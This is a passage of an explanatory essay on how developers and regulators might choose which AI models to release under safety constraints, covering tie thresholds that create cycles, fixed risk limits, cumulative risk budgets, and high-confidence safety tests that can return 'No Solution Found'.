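Under strict priority, performance matters only when two models have exactly the same probability of failure, but developers can only estimate these probabilities. Suppose two models both fail in 1% of uses and the developer tests each on 1,000 prompts. The two models will have the same number of failures only about 9% of the time. Otherwise, one model looks safer purely by chance, and the developer has to choose it even if it scores 40 on performance and the other scores 90.

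An obvious remedy is to treat small differences as ties. Suppose a developer does this for differences of up to 1 percentage point and has three methods to choose from:

| Method | Failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0% | 80 |
| E | 1.8% | 85 |
| F | 2.6% | 90 |

The failure rates of D and E differ by 0.8 points, which counts as a tie, so E wins because its score is higher. F beats E for the same reason. But F's failure rate is 1.6 points higher than D's, so D beats F. Every method loses to another one, so the developer has no best choice.

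A developer that compares each new method only with the previous one might never notice the cycle. Ten replacements that each added 0.8 percentage points would raise the failure rate from 1.0% to 9.0%, even though every step would count as a tie. Defining ties by statistical significance doesn't help, because several insignificant differences can add up to a significant one.

Comparing every method with the safest one available prevents the cycle but makes the choice depend on irrelevant options. With all three methods available, only D and E are within 1 point of the safest, so the developer chooses E, which has the better score. If D becomes unavailable, E is the safest and F is within 1 point of it, so the developer switches to F. This violates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls contraction consistency, the condition that an acceptable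 option stays acceptable when other options disappear.

| Rule | Choice from D, E and F | Choice from E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | D | E |
| Best score within 1 point of the safest | E | F |
| Best score with a failure rate of at most 2% | E | E |

A fixed limit avoids both problems because each method passes or fails regardless of how other methods score. Noisy estimates can still put a method on the wrong side of the limit, but they can't produce a cycle.

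### Limits, budgets and tests that can reject every model

The simplest workable rule is to exclude every method whose share of bad runs exceeds a fixed limit and choose the best performer among the rest. With a 1% limit, a developer would choose B from the original example, and with a 10% limit it would choose A. The developer also has to commit to releasing nothing if no method passes, because Tercan and Prabhu's ordering would still rank the failing methods and put the safest one first.

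One weakness is that safety improvements stop counting once the risk is below the limit. With a 5% limit, a method with a 4.9% risk would beat one with a 0.1% risk if its score were one point higher. A developer can correct this by also subtracting a penalty for the remaining risk from each method's score. The penalty then helps the developer choose among methods that meet the limit, and the limit still excludes the riskier ones if the penalty is set too low.

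A developer that releases models repeatedly can set a cumulative risk budget. To keep the chance of any catastrophe across 20 independent releases within 5%, it has to keep the risk of each release below about 0.26%. A simpler rule is to limit the sum of the individual probabilities. The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed this sum, so the developer doesn't need to know whether its models are likely to fail together.

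If the number of releases has no limit, the risk allowed for each one has to keep shrinking. A developer that started with a 5% risk budget and used half of what remained on each release could take a 2.5% risk with the first but only about 0.005% with the tenth. A new 5% budget every year would avoid this, but a developer that used all of it each year would have a 64% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within 20 years.

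Someone also has to decide whose risks count toward a budget. Huemer objects that under a risk budget, a jury might need stronger evidence to convict just because its members had taken a risk in an earlier trial. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person could be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, only because the first had used more of a lifetime budget. If each AI company had its own budget, a new company could release a model that an older company had to withhold. A regulator could avoid that by setting one budget for the whole industry. A shared budget is easier to defend for catastrophes than for criminal trials, because the public has an interest in the total risk regardless of which company causes it. The regulator would still have to divide the budget between companies.

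Limits and budgets both depend on knowing the failure probability, which is hard to estimate when developers can afford only a few runs. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, avoid estimating it for the training process by making a safety test part of the method. The user defines a safety requirement and chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting a model that violates it. The algorithm then works in four steps:

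1. Divide the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to find a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test part to calculate an upper confidence bound on how unsafe the model is.
4. Return the model if the bound meets the requirement, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Thomas and colleagues used this approach to predict students' grades without favoring men or women, and to adjust insulin doses for simulated patients without causing dangerously low blood sugar. If the statistical assumptions hold, the method guarantees that:

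P(the algorithm returns an unsafe model) ≤ δ

Setting δ = 5% limits the chance that each training attempt returns an unsafe model, but more than 5% of the returned models could be unsafe. If training can produce only unsafe models, up to 5% of attempts will return one, and every returned model will be unsafe. A developer that keeps trying with new data could have up to a 40% chance of getting an unsafe model within ten attempts. To keep the total chance at 5%, it could allow only 0.5% for each attempt.

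Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They use human preferences to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. Training maximizes helpfulness under a harm limit stricter than the one required, to leave some margin, and the resulting model must then pass a separate safety test. In experiments with three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method returned safe models with high probability.

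The guarantee covers the average harm score, so a model could pass despite a rare catastrophic failure that hardly changes the average. It also covers only the kinds of harm the scoring model detects, and more test data won't reveal the others. A developer could apply the limit to the failure rate across uses instead of the average score, but checking a very low limit would then require millions of test answers.
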